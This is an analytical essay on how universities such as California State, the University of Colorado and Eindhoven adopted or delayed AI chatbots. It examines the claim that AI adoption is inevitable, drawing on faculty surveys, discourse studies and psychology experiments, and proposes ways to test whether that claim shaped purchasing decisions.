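Between 16 and 30 April, the Boulder Faculty Assembly collected 207 faculty responses to a survey about the contract, which it published as *Responses to Open AI survey* (2026). About 67% likewise thought that the agreement amounted to an endorsement of AI that conflicted with their right to choose the learning tools for their courses. About 55% opposed giving all undergraduates enhanced AI from any company at that time.

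The assembly asked Boulder's faculty directly about the purchase, which California State did not do in its survey of 94,000 people. But the Boulder survey was small, any faculty member could choose to answer, and it opened on the day of a meeting where most speakers criticised the contract. The results show substantial opposition, but they don't show that most of Boulder's faculty shared it.

Drawing on respondents' comments, the Boulder Faculty Assembly's *Synthesis of OpenAI Contract Comments* makes a more practical proposal than simply cancelling. It recommends that the university not renew the contract and spend the money on training faculty and on the most advanced AI models for courses whose instructors request them. Fewer people would have access to AI tools, but the tools would be better. Instructors would also have more say in the decision, although students whose instructors never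 asked would get nothing.

The renewal gives faculty a better opportunity than they had in February. The system office paid for the first year, but after that each campus decides how many licences to fund. Boulder's faculty can now take their case to their own chancellor, who will have to pay for the licences from the campus budget. The assembly planned a second survey for November, before the year-end deadline.

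By early December 2026 there was still no public sign of what any of the campuses would do. They could well make different decisions from one another, and Denver could keep its licences even if Boulder gave them up. Faculty at Anschutz, the medical campus, had not shared the concerns common at the other three. Denver opened an AI Hub on 7 October, where faculty plan to hold lectures and teach students to use AI (Gonzales, 2026, *CU Denver officials believe a new hub could offer lessons to students*).

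## How documents and university leaders presented AI adoption as inevitable

When Buffalo State invited comments on its draft AI statement, some people asked why the university was promoting AI at all. Some university leaders elsewhere treated that question as settled. They made the inevitability claim, which is that they expected AI to spread through study and work whatever their own institution did, so the only open question was how to adopt it.

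People use the claim that AI is inevitable to argue for adopting it or for adapting to it, according to *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025), a paper about those who challenge the claim. Adopting and adapting are easy to confuse, but the computing instructors who moved their exams back to paper adapted to AI without adopting it.

### Five statements in one claim

The inevitability claim usually joins several statements that need different kinds of evidence:

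| Statement | What kind of statement it is | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Students already use AI | A fact about the present | Surveys finding that few of them do |
| Employers will expect graduates to use AI | A prediction | Graduates without AI skills doing just as well in the job market |
| AI systems will keep improving | A prediction | New systems doing no better than old ones on the same tasks |
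| The university cannot stop this | A claim about the university's power | A university that did stop it |
| The university should therefore adopt AI | A recommendation | Costs that outweigh the benefits, or a better alternative |

The fourth statement is ambiguous because "this" can mean several things. Although a university can't stop students from using a chatbot at home on their own accounts, it can easily decline to buy one, just as Vanderbilt turned off an AI detector that it had never asked for. The claim that AI is unstoppable may be true of private use, but it is not true of university contracts.

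Even if the first four statements are true, the recommendation doesn't follow from them. Driessens and Pischetola point out in *Danish university policies on generative AI* that sustainability is already a criterion in universities' travel and investment policies. These universities presumably don't think they can stop people from flying, but they can decide how much flying to pay for. Driessens and Pischetola want them to make the same kind of decision about whether to use particular AI technologies.

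Getting from the facts to "should adopt" takes a further premise about what a university is for, or about the results of not adopting. Here are some candidates:

- **A university should teach the tools that employers expect.** This is a fairly good reason for AI training in some programmes, but a weaker one for giving an account to every student and employee.
- **Students will use AI on worse terms if the university doesn't provide it.** This could justify a licence with good privacy protection, if students use it. At California State, about a quarter of the students who used ChatGPT were using the university's version in autumn 2025.
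- **The benefits exceed the costs.** This is the usual test for any purchase, and the popularity of AI outside the university does little to show that a product passes it.

The claim that AI adoption is inevitable can weaken the case for buying a licence. If students will learn to use AI whatever the university does, they won't fall behind if it doesn't buy one. Leaders who warn that students will fall behind are assuming that some won't get access, or won't learn to use AI well, without help. That may well be true, but it is an argument about fairness or teaching, and it is just as strong without the inevitability claim.

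### The same language before ChatGPT

Business leaders were using this kind of argument long before chatbots. Leonardi and Jackson (2004), in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, studied how executives explained two American mergers to the public: Qwest's takeover of the telephone company US West, and AOL's of Time Warner. They collected nearly 250 news articles from 1998 to 2002, along with speeches and press releases, and looked for three themes:

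- Technology changes society, and society does not shape technology.
- The development of technology and its consequences are inevitable.
- Progress is good, and nobody needs to argue for it.

Leonardi and Jackson argued that executives who talk like this can present their own decision as something technology required, which makes it hard to contest. They said that this works whether or not the account of technology is accurate. So a prediction about AI could be entirely correct and still be a way of ending a discussion too early. (Time Warner spun AOL off in 2009, so that merger at least was reversible.)

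In *Indeterminacy and the Discourse of Inevitability in International Technology Management*, Leonardi (2008) made the related argument that when organisations introduce new technology, deterministic talk makes the relationship between the technology and a culture look fixed, even though it is open.

Scholars of higher education were also writing about AI in this way before ChatGPT. For *Discourses of artificial intelligence in higher education* (2022), Bearman, Ryan and Ajjawi searched ten leading higher education journals for articles published up to November 2020 that used the term "artificial intelligence". They found 92 and analysed the 29 that engaged meaningfully with the term. Their review appeared about five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

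Bearman and colleagues identify two main ways of talking about AI in these articles, one of which they call the "Discourse of imperative response". Writers described a huge technological change and concluded that universities, staff and students had to respond. Some were enthusiastic, and one 2020 article called the transformation of universities "imperative for their survival". Others feared that data systems were taking over teachers' judgement, and wanted universities to resist. Both groups treated the change as something that was happening to universities.

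Only five of the 29 articles discussed or gave a definition of AI, and four of those were from the 1980s. Most of the writers therefore called for a response to AI without defining it. The AI they wrote about also changed a great deal. In 1985, one author argued that students needed to understand expert systems, an early form of AI that relied largely on hand-written rules.

This history shows that the sense of urgency is much older than the products universities were buying in 2025. The urgency could still have been justified by then, since people can make a prediction 40 years too early and eventually be right. Bearman and colleagues studied journal articles, which university leaders may never have read.

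University leaders may have read about AI in the press. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (Pedersen, 2024) examined articles that mentioned ChatGPT in *The Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper, and *The Economist*, up to 20 May 2023. Of the 55 articles related to education, 27 described AI's capabilities as overwhelming, 18 discussed impending job losses and 19 dealt with fear, vulnerability or threats to human existence. Pedersen argues that this hype, including threats of inevitable further deployment, encouraged students to adopt generative AI and partly imposed it on educators. The counts support the claim that coverage was often dramatic, but they can't show that it changed what students did. Many students may have tried ChatGPT simply because it was free and could help with their essays.

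### University guidelines and "responsible realism"

Guersenzvaig and Monett (2026), in *Resisting Enchantment and Determinism*, looked for this kind of language in universities' own documents. They analysed about 40 public guidelines on AI in English, German and Spanish, mostly from European universities, and identified nine recurring patterns. They discussed four of these in detail:

- Treating AI adoption as inevitable
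- Exaggerating what AI can do
- Making misleading comparisons between AI and human intelligence
- "Ethics and critical washing", which means examining ethical problems superficially and without consequences

They also introduced the term "responsible realism" for the stance of a university that admits commercial AI causes harm, promotes it anyway, and leaves users to limit the harm through "responsible use".

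Suppose a guideline warns that chatbots can be biased, that companies trained them on other people's work without permission, and that data centres consume a lot of energy. It then encourages staff to explore the tools responsibly. A lecturer can check a chatbot's answer for bias but can't change how the company got its training data or powers its data centres. The lecturer can only avoid contributing to these last two problems by not using the chatbot, even though the guideline encourages its use. The university, however, can choose a different supplier, negotiate terms or buy nothing.

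*When Responsibility Enables Ethics Washing*, Guersenzvaig and Monett's March 2026 revision of their paper, describes inevitability as one of the premises behind responsible realism. If adoption will happen anyway, there is little point in asking whether the harms are a reason to refuse, so the discussion turns to how users should behave. They argue that universities thereby shield themselves from accountability while still claiming to have acted responsibly, and that the responsibility of AI companies is also overlooked.

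Gu and colleagues raised a similar concern about computing courses, that instructors who leave students to face the consequences of relying on AI divert responsibility from the companies that released the tools with few guardrails. Some of the instructors pointed out that some software comes with AI already installed, so students may not have chosen to use it.

The main limitation of Guersenzvaig and Monett's study is that it does not give frequencies. They picked out more than 30 fragments as examples of rhetorical moves, so readers can't tell whether responsible realism appears in five of the 40 documents or 35. The revised version relies on "critical case selection", or choosing cases that are especially useful for testing an idea. This is a reasonable way to develop a concept, but it can't show how common it is. Monett and 17 others also wrote a well-known paper against the adoption of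 AI in universities, so the two papers are not fully independent criticisms.

Studies that do give frequencies measured something other than claims of inevitability. Mehreen and colleagues found that nearly every university they studied had a rule making users responsible for AI's errors. That rule is only one part of responsible realism, and a university could have it without promoting AI at all. LaFrance classified the tone of the flagships' texts.

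It is also hard to judge a university's conduct from its guidelines alone. California State offers training in responsible use, which fits the pattern. But it also got OpenAI to agree not to train models on its users' data, so the university itself took some responsibility for protecting their privacy.

Some universities avoided admitting AI's harms by not mentioning them. Driessens and Pischetola found that Danish university policies dealt mainly with the integrity of assessment, the legality of data and the truthfulness of AI output, and mostly left out the labour and energy that AI requires. These policies don't fit responsible realism, which requires a university to acknowledge a harm before passing responsibility for it to users.

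Other documents promoted AI with a qualification so vague that it was hard to disagree with. Milburn and Raley's *Inappropriate AI* describes university strategies that promise to adopt AI only "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". In principle this could mean not using AI at all, but in practice it postpones the difficult decisions about what is appropriate and who judges.

In Britain, the emphasis on users' responsibility may vary with the type of university. *Framing AI in Higher Education* (2025) compared student guidance from three highly selective universities and three less selective ones. The selective universities often stressed each student's accountability for using AI properly, in rather authoritarian language, while the others explained more. Six universities are too few to establish a general difference. A University of Liverpool document quoted by Illingworth clearly takes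 the stricter approach, suggesting that a student who refuses to declare AI use may be hiding that the work isn't their own.

Illingworth also recommends four policies as models, and two of them do not assume that everyone will use AI. Canterbury Christ Church University asks students to consider whether they "really need" generative AI for a task. Under the Durham policy for theological colleges, teachers should not create an environment in which heavy AI use is "unavoidable". This implies that teachers can make heavy use unavoidable or prevent this, which is almost the opposite of saying that AI adoption is inevitable.

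### Two California State officials

Ed Clark and Leslie Kennedy defended California State's contract with OpenAI in a 2025 interview with LAist. Clark predicted that "every industry, every academic field, every discipline" would use AI tools, and Kennedy said that AI would transform "everything we do in our lives". When LAist asked about spending nearly $17 million during a budget crisis, Kennedy replied that the university still had to prepare half a million students for the future, and so "we can't stop innovation".

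These remarks contain all three of Leonardi and Jackson's themes, but most optimistic talk about technology probably does too. The comparisons the two officials made are more useful to examine.

Clark compared AI to the internet. The comparison is sensible for judging whether a general-purpose technology can spread to nearly every field, but less helpful for deciding how a university should respond, as Kennedy's own examples show. Kennedy, who also teaches part-time, recalled that students used to copy and paste from the internet into their papers, and that Wikipedia later "upset the apple cart" because everyone was citing it. Both problems had since subsided.

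But universities spent heavily on networks and computers for the internet, while Wikipedia became just as ordinary a part of student life without universities having to buy it. Instructors could also go on telling students not to cite it. A large contract looks reasonable if AI is like the internet, but if it is like Wikipedia, the university mostly needs good rules about using it. The fact that both became normal doesn't show which one AI resembles more.

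Clark also told a story about a San Francisco taxi driver who saw self-driving cars everywhere and was ready for another job, but needed someone to tell him what to do next. Clark thought that helping such people was part of a university's mission. This explains why a university should respond to the change, which the inevitability claim does not. It is a good reason to offer retraining, but not necessarily to adopt ChatGPT, because the driver's next job might have nothing to do with it.

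Clark treated the spread of AI as settled, but he acknowledged limits to what it could do. He said that 80% accuracy was not good enough where safety was at stake, and mentioned an Australian bank that had replaced workers with AI and then hired them back. He also treated the choice of supplier as open, since he thought a better product than ChatGPT might come along.

At the end of the interview, Clark invited critics to join the effort. "If you don't join us, you can't help us shape the future," Clark said, comparing those who stay out to people who complain about an election in which they didn't vote. Read generously, this is a promise to listen to people who are worried about AI. For example, Clark said the university would measure environmental impact, and someone who cares about that could help decide how.

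The comparison with an election has a serious weakness. Voters can choose a candidate who opposes the government's plans, but critics at California State had no chance to vote on the contract before the university signed it. One way for faculty to take part was to propose projects for teaching AI literacy. They sent in more than 400 proposals, and the university gave 63 of them grants of up to $60,000. Participation was substantial, but it was open only to people who wanted to bring AI into the curriculum in some form. The faculty union also demanded negotiations the day after the announcement, so it is unfair to suggest that critics had chosen not to take part.

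The two officials were explaining a decision their university had already made, so their words are good evidence of how they justified the contract in public but much weaker evidence of why the university signed it.

### Those who reject the claim

The *Open Letter* (2025) to Dutch universities, dated 27 June, opposed the uncritical use of AI by students, faculty and university leaders. It also called on universities to reconsider their direct financial relationships with AI companies.

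*Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, by Guest, Suarez and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and later in the journal *Digital Culture and Education*. It rejects the ideas that universities must embrace the future, that the current excitement about AI is unlike earlier hype, and that all students either cheat with AI or need to use it. Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary* reports that Olivia Guest, the lead author, sees inevitability as "just a marketing frame" that the industry promotes.

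AI companies benefit when universities believe they have no choice but to adopt AI. This is a reason to check the claim carefully, but it doesn't suggest that the claim is false, because companies can also profit from true claims.

Guest also compares AI companies to tobacco companies, which used research they had funded at universities to defend their products. This is a good argument for looking at who pays for AI research, but a much weaker one about AI itself, which might be useful to students even if its makers fund research for selfish reasons. However, institutions managed to restrict tobacco after it had become extremely common, so widespread use is not always permanent.

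Some of the criticism came from people whose job is to help instructors teach. Mitchell-Yellin (2024), a philosopher who specialises in ethics and directs a university teaching centre, calls the argument in his title, *AI is here to stay, so we may as well learn*, a cop-out. He objects to discussions that treat AI use as ethical whenever it stays within a university's narrow rules, and thinks people should also ask how AI affects the pursuit of truth.

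Replication Index's *Against the “Against”* (2025), a reply written with ChatGPT's help to Guest and colleagues, complains that they treat all use of AI as uncritical. It argues that careful use can speed up learning, make it fairer and sharpen critical thinking. This is a fair reminder that rejecting the inevitability claim does not settle whether AI is good for education. A university that feels free to refuse AI could still reasonably adopt it in some courses.

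### Evidence for the factual parts

Recent surveys strongly support the claim that students in Britain already use AI. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) reported that the share of undergraduates using generative AI for assessments had risen from 53% to 88% in a year. *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that this share had reached 94%, and that 95% used AI in some form. Kortext, an education technology company, sponsored both surveys, which each had just over 1,000 respondents.

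In the 2025 survey, students most commonly used AI to explain concepts, summarise articles and suggest research ideas. The 94% figure is not the share of students who hand in work written by AI.

Stephenson and Armstrong wrote in *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026) that the question was no longer whether students use AI, "but how well they use it". The survey shows that students use AI, but moving on to how well they use it is a choice that leaves out whether they should use it for a particular essay or exam. Times Higher Education reported in *‘Near universal’ student AI use leading to ‘polarised views’* (2026) that students were divided over whether AI was helping or hindering their learning and well-being.

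High use is also compatible with Guest's claim that large numbers of students would support a ban on ChatGPT and similar tools in universities. A student might prefer that nobody on the course used AI, but use it anyway because everyone else does. Surveys of use can't distinguish this student from one who likes AI. A ban would help such students only if the university could enforce it. The claim that universities can't stop AI use seems largely true of unsupervised work but is mostly false of supervised exams.

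There is less evidence about employers. Gu and colleagues interviewed a computing instructor who had heard from graduates that Amazon and Microsoft ordered staff to use AI. This second-hand account covers only two technology companies, but it fits what Clark said about employers' expectations. According to Illingworth, 68% of students in the 2026 survey considered AI skills essential, but students can't know what employers will want in ten years either. An employer that requires AI use might also prefer to train new staff on its own systems.

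AI has improved, as predicted, and faster than many critics expected. The Radboud University article's claim that AI "is not able to produce actual, qualitative academic work" was already too sweeping in 2025. That May, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply certain matrices (grids of numbers) in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needed. AI systems have become much more capable since then. Anyone who opposed AI in universities only because it couldn't do serious academic work now needs a different argument.

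Guest worries that students who learn to automate their work won't develop skills such as critical thinking and writing, and won't know what to do when something goes wrong. This concern doesn't depend on AI being bad at academic work, since students have more reason to write their own essays when a chatbot writes poor ones. As AI improves, it becomes more useful to people who already have these skills, but it can also do more of the exercises that would teach them to students. So these improvements can be a reason both to use AI in an advanced research project and to keep it out of a first-year writing course.

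## Whether the claim of inevitability changed what was decided

University leaders who called AI adoption inevitable may have been defending purchases they would have made anyway. The claim changed a decision only if the university would have decided differently without it, given the same student use of AI and the same price from the supplier. Nobody can directly observe what the university would have decided in that case.

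The claim could also have narrowed the discussion without changing its result. A committee that never considered refusing a chatbot might have bought it even after a full debate.

### Four signs of a narrowed discussion

If the claim did narrow the discussion, the records of a purchase should show some of these signs:

- **No option to refuse.** The people deciding compare products, prices and launch dates, but nobody asks them to consider buying nothing.
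- **Late consultation.** The university asks for views after it has committed itself.
- **Evaluation of how, not whether.** Surveys and reviews ask how people use the product or what training they need, and leave out whether the university should have it.
- **No terms for stopping.** The university does not say what result would lead it to end the service. An expiry date gives it a chance to stop, but no reason to.

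These signs are weak evidence unless they can be compared with a university that decided differently. A Dutch university that held back an AI assistant is a better comparison than the several universities described earlier that dropped AI detectors, because hardly anyone thought detectors were inevitable.

### Eindhoven waits for better terms

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that drafts emails, analyses documents and prepares presentations inside programs such as Word and Outlook. In December 2024, SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, advised its members not to use it for now (PONT Data&Privacy, *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now*, 2024). SURF and outside specialists had carried out a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of how a product could affect people's personal data, and found four high risks.

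Staff and students could not get around this advice because they needed their institution's permission to switch Copilot on, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025).

Eindhoven University of Technology responded by offering Copilot only in a trial with fifty employees, fewer than 1% of its staff. Its privacy team would study the assessment to see how the trial could continue, while SURF pressed Microsoft to change the software. The university said that similar talks with Microsoft had "previously led to good results" (*Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's Copilot*, from Cursor, the university's news site).

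The talks did improve the product. In September 2025 SURF announced that Microsoft had taken measures on all four high risks, and that two of them now counted as medium, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. Privacy Company, which did the assessment, still wanted institutions to write clear AI policies, block Copilot's access to Bing, and monitor the quality of its output. Institutions also had to decide which work and learning tasks were safe enough. A reassessment in May 2026 left the advice unchanged, and Microsoft presented this as confirmation that public bodies could use Copilot responsibly (Kimmijser, *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*).

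So an institution that waited nine months could get Copilot with fewer privacy risks. The risks fell largely because SURF negotiated with Microsoft alongside the Dutch government. A single American campus would have had less influence over the company, though California State might have had a lot, since it had half a million licences to buy.

Eindhoven delayed one product over privacy but did not reject AI. It ran the trial to find out what the technology might mean for the university, so its leaders may well have expected AI to spread.

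### The signs in three cases

| Sign | California State | Colorado | Eindhoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to refuse | Probably present: the known documents discuss suppliers | Apparently present before signing, but not afterwards | Absent: SURF advised against using the product |
| Late consultation | Mostly present: a committee had recommended access for all, but few people knew of the contract | Present | Absent for privacy specialists, unclear for teachers and students |
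| Evaluation of how, not whether | Present: the survey of 94,000 people left out the contract | Partly present: the university built training, while faculty asked about the purchase itself | Absent on privacy, but the assessment did not cover learning |
| No terms for stopping | Partly present: it can cancel each year, but has published no test | Partly present, for the same reason | Absent: wider use had to wait for privacy fixes |

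At California State, Martha Kenney was still arguing in 2026 that refusal "needs to be a position that's on the table", as she told NPR. Her criticism was fair as applied to the public discussion, but the minutes that would show whether anyone had proposed buying nothing are not public. The available evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that the claim of inevitability probably changed what was decided.

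At Colorado, the Boulder Faculty Assembly's March resolution asked for a postponement rather than outright refusal, citing the contract's privacy and indemnification clauses, the lack of training on bias, and the absence of an ethics policy. The assembly's later summary of faculty comments recommended not renewing the contract and described a general impression that administrators had pushed it through "with no input from CU Boulder faculty" (Boulder Faculty Assembly).

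The University of Colorado postponed student access to ChatGPT because of concerns about data security and the quick timeline, according to Denver7's *University of Colorado delaying ChatGPT student access after pushback*. It used the delay mainly to improve the launch. Alex Goryachev wrote on a personal blog that students got their accounts on 14 August, but only after completing an AI literacy course, and that faculty and staff had until 25 September to finish their own version or lose access. The university took the same approach to the environment in its announcement, *ChatGPT Edu soon to be available*, where it called the energy that AI uses "a real sustainability challenge" and promised to teach students to limit their impact.

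The four signs are consistent with the inevitability claim having narrowed the discussion, but they also appear in ordinary software purchases. A university that replaces its email system rarely asks staff whether they want email, and it usually tells them about the new supplier after signing the contract. The signs would be good evidence that the claim narrowed the discussion only if they were much rarer in purchases where nobody made it, and nobody seems to have counted how often they occur in those purchases.

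Colorado showed nearly the same signs as California State, though its leaders defended the contract in much less sweeping terms, at least in public. This is a reason to doubt that the signs are rarer where leaders rely less on the claim of inevitability. The president pointed to the accounts people already had. The Boulder provost stressed that the agreement did not require anyone to use AI in teaching or research and did not reduce faculty authority over teaching or assessment (Stevens (2026), in *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement*). Neither argument depends on a prediction.

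### How people judge outcomes they expect

Psychologists have found a way in which the claim could work. People tend to like an outcome more when they think it is coming.

In the week before the American presidential election of 2000, Kay, Jimenez and Jost tested whether a forecast of the result changed how desirable people found each outcome (*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, 2002). They surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person first read one of five forecasts, supposedly from experts with an excellent record, which ranged from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. They then rated how desirable each man's election would be, on a scale from 1 to 9.

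Republicans rated a Gore presidency as more desirable when they had read that Gore was likely to win. Democrats did the same for Bush, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. Each party's supporters also liked their own candidate less when he looked likely to lose. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern, which suggests that the effect depends on having a stake in the outcome.

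In the second experiment, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was either very large or very small, and either an increase or a decrease. Students rated a large change as more desirable (or less undesirable) the more likely it was, even if it was an increase. The likelihood of a small change made no difference to their ratings.

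Participants who saw the election forecasts had also learned what other voters wanted, so some may just have been following the majority. The tuition experiment avoided this problem because its forecast was about what the trustees would do. University leaders often combine the two messages, saying both that AI is coming and that everyone already uses it.

Expecting a tuition increase made students dislike it less, but they still preferred a cut, no matter how likely either was. A professor who dislikes a chatbot contract but thinks it is inevitable might likewise object to it less strongly and still vote against it.

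Later experiments found almost the opposite when an outcome was likely but not certain. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, studied 76 students. They told some that lower city speed limits would definitely take effect, and others that the limits would take effect if officials voted for them, which was likely. Among frequent drivers, those told the change was certain liked lower limits more than those who had read about no such law, while those told it was likely liked them less. Other students did not show these differences.

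In a larger experiment with 258 Americans, a ban on using a phone while driving made people place less value on doing so if the ban was certain to take effect, but more if there was even a small chance that it wouldn't. Neither effect appeared when the ban applied to India.

This seems hard to reconcile with the Stanford students, who came to terms with a fee increase that was only 80% likely. Perhaps people resist when a rule takes away something they like doing and they still have a chance to save it. If so, telling faculty that AI adoption is certain could backfire at a university whose contract comes up for renewal every year. Colorado's faculty did resist, though they had many other reasons to.

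People's judgements also change once an outcome has happened. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, reported three field studies of this, which the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* summarises:

- San Franciscans surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles were more positive about it than those surveyed on the Tuesday before.
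- Ontario smokers answered questions before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and again later. Those whose second survey came after the ban reported having done less of their smoking in those places than they had said at first. Those whose second survey came just before the ban did not change their answers.
- Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the three days after his inauguration than before it. This was true even of people who had preferred another candidate or thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

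A simple alternative explanation for the water-bottle result is that people found the ban less of a nuisance than they had feared. This fits the inauguration result less well, since three days gave people very little experience of the new presidency. The effect also varies by person and by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's decision in Roe v. Wade, while the Court's decision on same-sex marriage shifted attitudes less.

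### From individuals to committees

None of these experiments studied a committee. They measured how people felt about outcomes that millions of voters would decide together, or that someone else would decide, as with the Stanford students, who could not set their own fees.

This makes the findings more relevant to the people who heard about an AI contract than to those who signed it. A chief information officer choosing between suppliers is in the position of Stanford's trustees, not its students. The mechanism could affect such an officer only if they believed the decision was not really the university's to make. The inevitability claim encourages that belief, but establishing whether decision-makers held it would require reading their memos and emails.

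If people grow more favourable once a change takes effect, as the field studies suggest, a university that consults after a launch will find less opposition than one that consults before it. Laurin expects polls taken in advance to overestimate the opposition that eventually appears. Lower opposition after the launch is still poor evidence that buying the product was wise, because people may have talked themselves into accepting it.

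The Boulder assembly ran a survey in late April, about a month after Colorado's faculty and staff got their accounts, and most of the 207 respondents were still critical. A survey before the launch could have shown whether opposition had softened, but there was none. The assembly's planned second survey could show a change since April, though people who had given up on the issue might not answer.

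### Experiments with messages about AI

The closest thing to an experiment on the inevitability claim is a March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who randomly divided the respondents into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, including teaching, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group was given no date.

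Reading a predicted date made people slightly more worried about losing jobs to technology but hardly changed their support for policies such as retraining, a basic income or limits on automation, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Of the three dates, only 2060 clearly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable.

This is some evidence against the idea that a prediction about AI is enough to change what people want done. But the experiment varied when AI was predicted to arrive, and no participant was told that resistance was pointless. AI has also improved a great deal since March 2024, so people may now take such predictions more seriously.

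Other experiments come at the question from further away:

- *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that people felt more regret after choosing to rely on AI, but that this weakened when they had read that using AI was the norm. Influence from colleagues and from supervisors had similar effects. A committee member might likewise find it easier to back a risky purchase if every other university seems to be making it.
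- *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) used a version of Newcomb's problem, in which people can take a guaranteed reward as well as a second, uncertain one, or take only the uncertain one. If they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, between 42% and 45% gave up the guaranteed reward, compared with about 15% when a random mechanism replaced the AI. Predictions from human experts had a slightly larger effect than those from AI in a later comparison, so the result may have more to do with trusting predictions than with AI.

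Frimpong and Hogan (2026) describe a more direct test with students in *AI Fatalism's Impact on Perceived Job Outcomes*. They define "AI fatalism" as the belief that AI has already determined what will happen and that individual effort makes no difference. Their experiment tries to induce this belief by having students compare themselves with AI output. They were still collecting data when they wrote.

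There is also evidence that people can accept the inevitability claim and still deliberate. *Hospital Human Resource Managers’ Perspectives on Organizational Readiness for Generative AI Skills*, an interview study, found that managers did not regard generative AI as optional in the long term. Yet they did not conclude that all staff had to learn it now, and their position was closer to "we are not yet organizationally ready to require it universally". Eindhoven acted similarly. Whether leaders think AI has to come this year may matter more than whether they think it is coming at all.

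### Other reasons to buy

California State and Colorado also had ordinary reasons to buy ChatGPT, and could have signed the same contracts even if nobody had called AI inevitable.

More than 28,000 people at Boulder had opened public ChatGPT accounts with their university email addresses before the contract, according to Bucket List Community News. But heavy use did not lead every university to buy accounts for everyone. The University of Illinois also looked at who was already using ChatGPT and consulted IT professionals across the university, then negotiated a licence that individual units could choose to pay for (University of Illinois, *ChatGPT Edu arrives at U of I*, 2025). Usage can therefore explain why a university wanted a contract, but not how many accounts it bought.

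**Data in free tools.** The privacy risk from 28,000 personal accounts at Boulder is a good reason to offer those users something safer. Dutch universities also had privacy concerns, and SURF advised against Copilot because of its own. The two responses are consistent if the risk at Boulder came from what people were already doing, and the risk in the Netherlands came from what Copilot might do with documents it would gain access to. But keeping Copilot switched off would not have stopped anyone at Eindhoven from pasting a document into a free chatbot.

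California State gave accounts to faculty and staff before students, which is evidence that equal access for students wasn't its main motive. The evidence is only mild, because the order could also reflect caution about students. Illinois sold its accounts to faculty and staff, which did nothing for students who couldn't afford their own.

Low prices best explain why some universities bought accounts for everyone. At the price California State paid, leaving people out saves little. At Illinois's much higher price for single accounts, a university would naturally let each unit decide whether to buy them. Price explains renewals less well, since the University of South Carolina renewed at a higher cost per person.

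California State's leaders mentioned branding in a planning document a month before the contract, which is better evidence that competition was a motive than anything officials said afterwards. When the chancellor, Mildred García, announced the partnership, she told reporters that no other university system was doing anything like it at that scale, according to NPR. A wish to stand out explains early purchases better than late ones, because a chatbot does little to distinguish a university once every other university offers one. Neither the document nor García's remark shows that the university expected to attract more students.

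These reasons were probably enough for California State and Colorado to buy something, and low prices help explain why they bought so much. The contracts alone are therefore not proof that the inevitability claim changed their decisions.

But the claim of inevitability can also make some of the other reasons more persuasive. Unequal access to a chatbot matters much more if every student will need one. A university that thought AI was optional could treat it like a private tutor, which some students pay for and most universities do not provide for everyone. Without the claim, the fairness argument might have seemed less urgent.

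The five reasons explain the decision to buy better than they explain the lack of terms for stopping. A university that buys because the price is low, or because data is leaking, can still say what result would make it cancel. Both reasons suggest obvious tests, such as whether people move from their free accounts to the licensed one. Haste and habit may be to blame, but if the claim of inevitability had an effect, it would probably show most clearly in the lack of terms for stopping.

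### A comparison that could settle it

Colorado's four campuses can be compared because they share the contract's price and privacy terms. If Boulder and Denver make different decisions about renewal, those terms are unlikely to be the reason. But four campuses are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they differ in other ways, including how worried their faculty were.

A larger study could follow perhaps 60 public universities that received an offer from an AI company in the same year, including those that declined. Purchase orders would identify only the buyers, so researchers would need to request the offers as well. They would then match universities on the things that could produce a purchase without the claim:

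- the number of personal AI accounts under university email addresses
- the price offered
- size, budget and recent enrolment
- whether competing universities had already bought

To test whether the claim of inevitability changed decisions, one team could read the memos and briefing papers written beforehand and rate how strongly they presented adoption as unavoidable. Another team, without seeing those ratings, would record whether the options included buying nothing, when consultation began, and whether the university set terms for stopping. The claim would be a more plausible cause than it is now if universities where it was strong were much more likely than otherwise similar ones to leave out the option of buying nothing, consult late, and set no terms for stopping.

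Such a study could still get cause and effect backwards, because officials who have already decided to buy AI may call it inevitable to win over everyone else. Reading only early documents helps, but people can make up their minds before they write anything down.

An experiment could test whether the claim of inevitability changes what committees decide. Researchers could recruit committees of faculty, IT staff and administrators and brief them all on the same chatbot contract, with identical figures for use, price and privacy risks. Half the committees would also read that AI adoption is coming whatever the university does, so they should consider how to manage it. The other half would read that the university can adopt, delay or decline. Researchers would mainly measure whether anyone seriously discussed declining, and would also record the vote and any terms for stopping.

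The experiment would not need to be very large. If 60% of committees discussed declining after the open briefing and 30% did so after the briefing that presented adoption as inevitable, about 42 committees in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. The opposite result is also possible, since drivers in Laurin and colleagues' study valued a freedom more when they were likely to lose it. Some committees might discuss declining because a briefing had told them there was no point.

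## What the university record suggests about adopting AI agents

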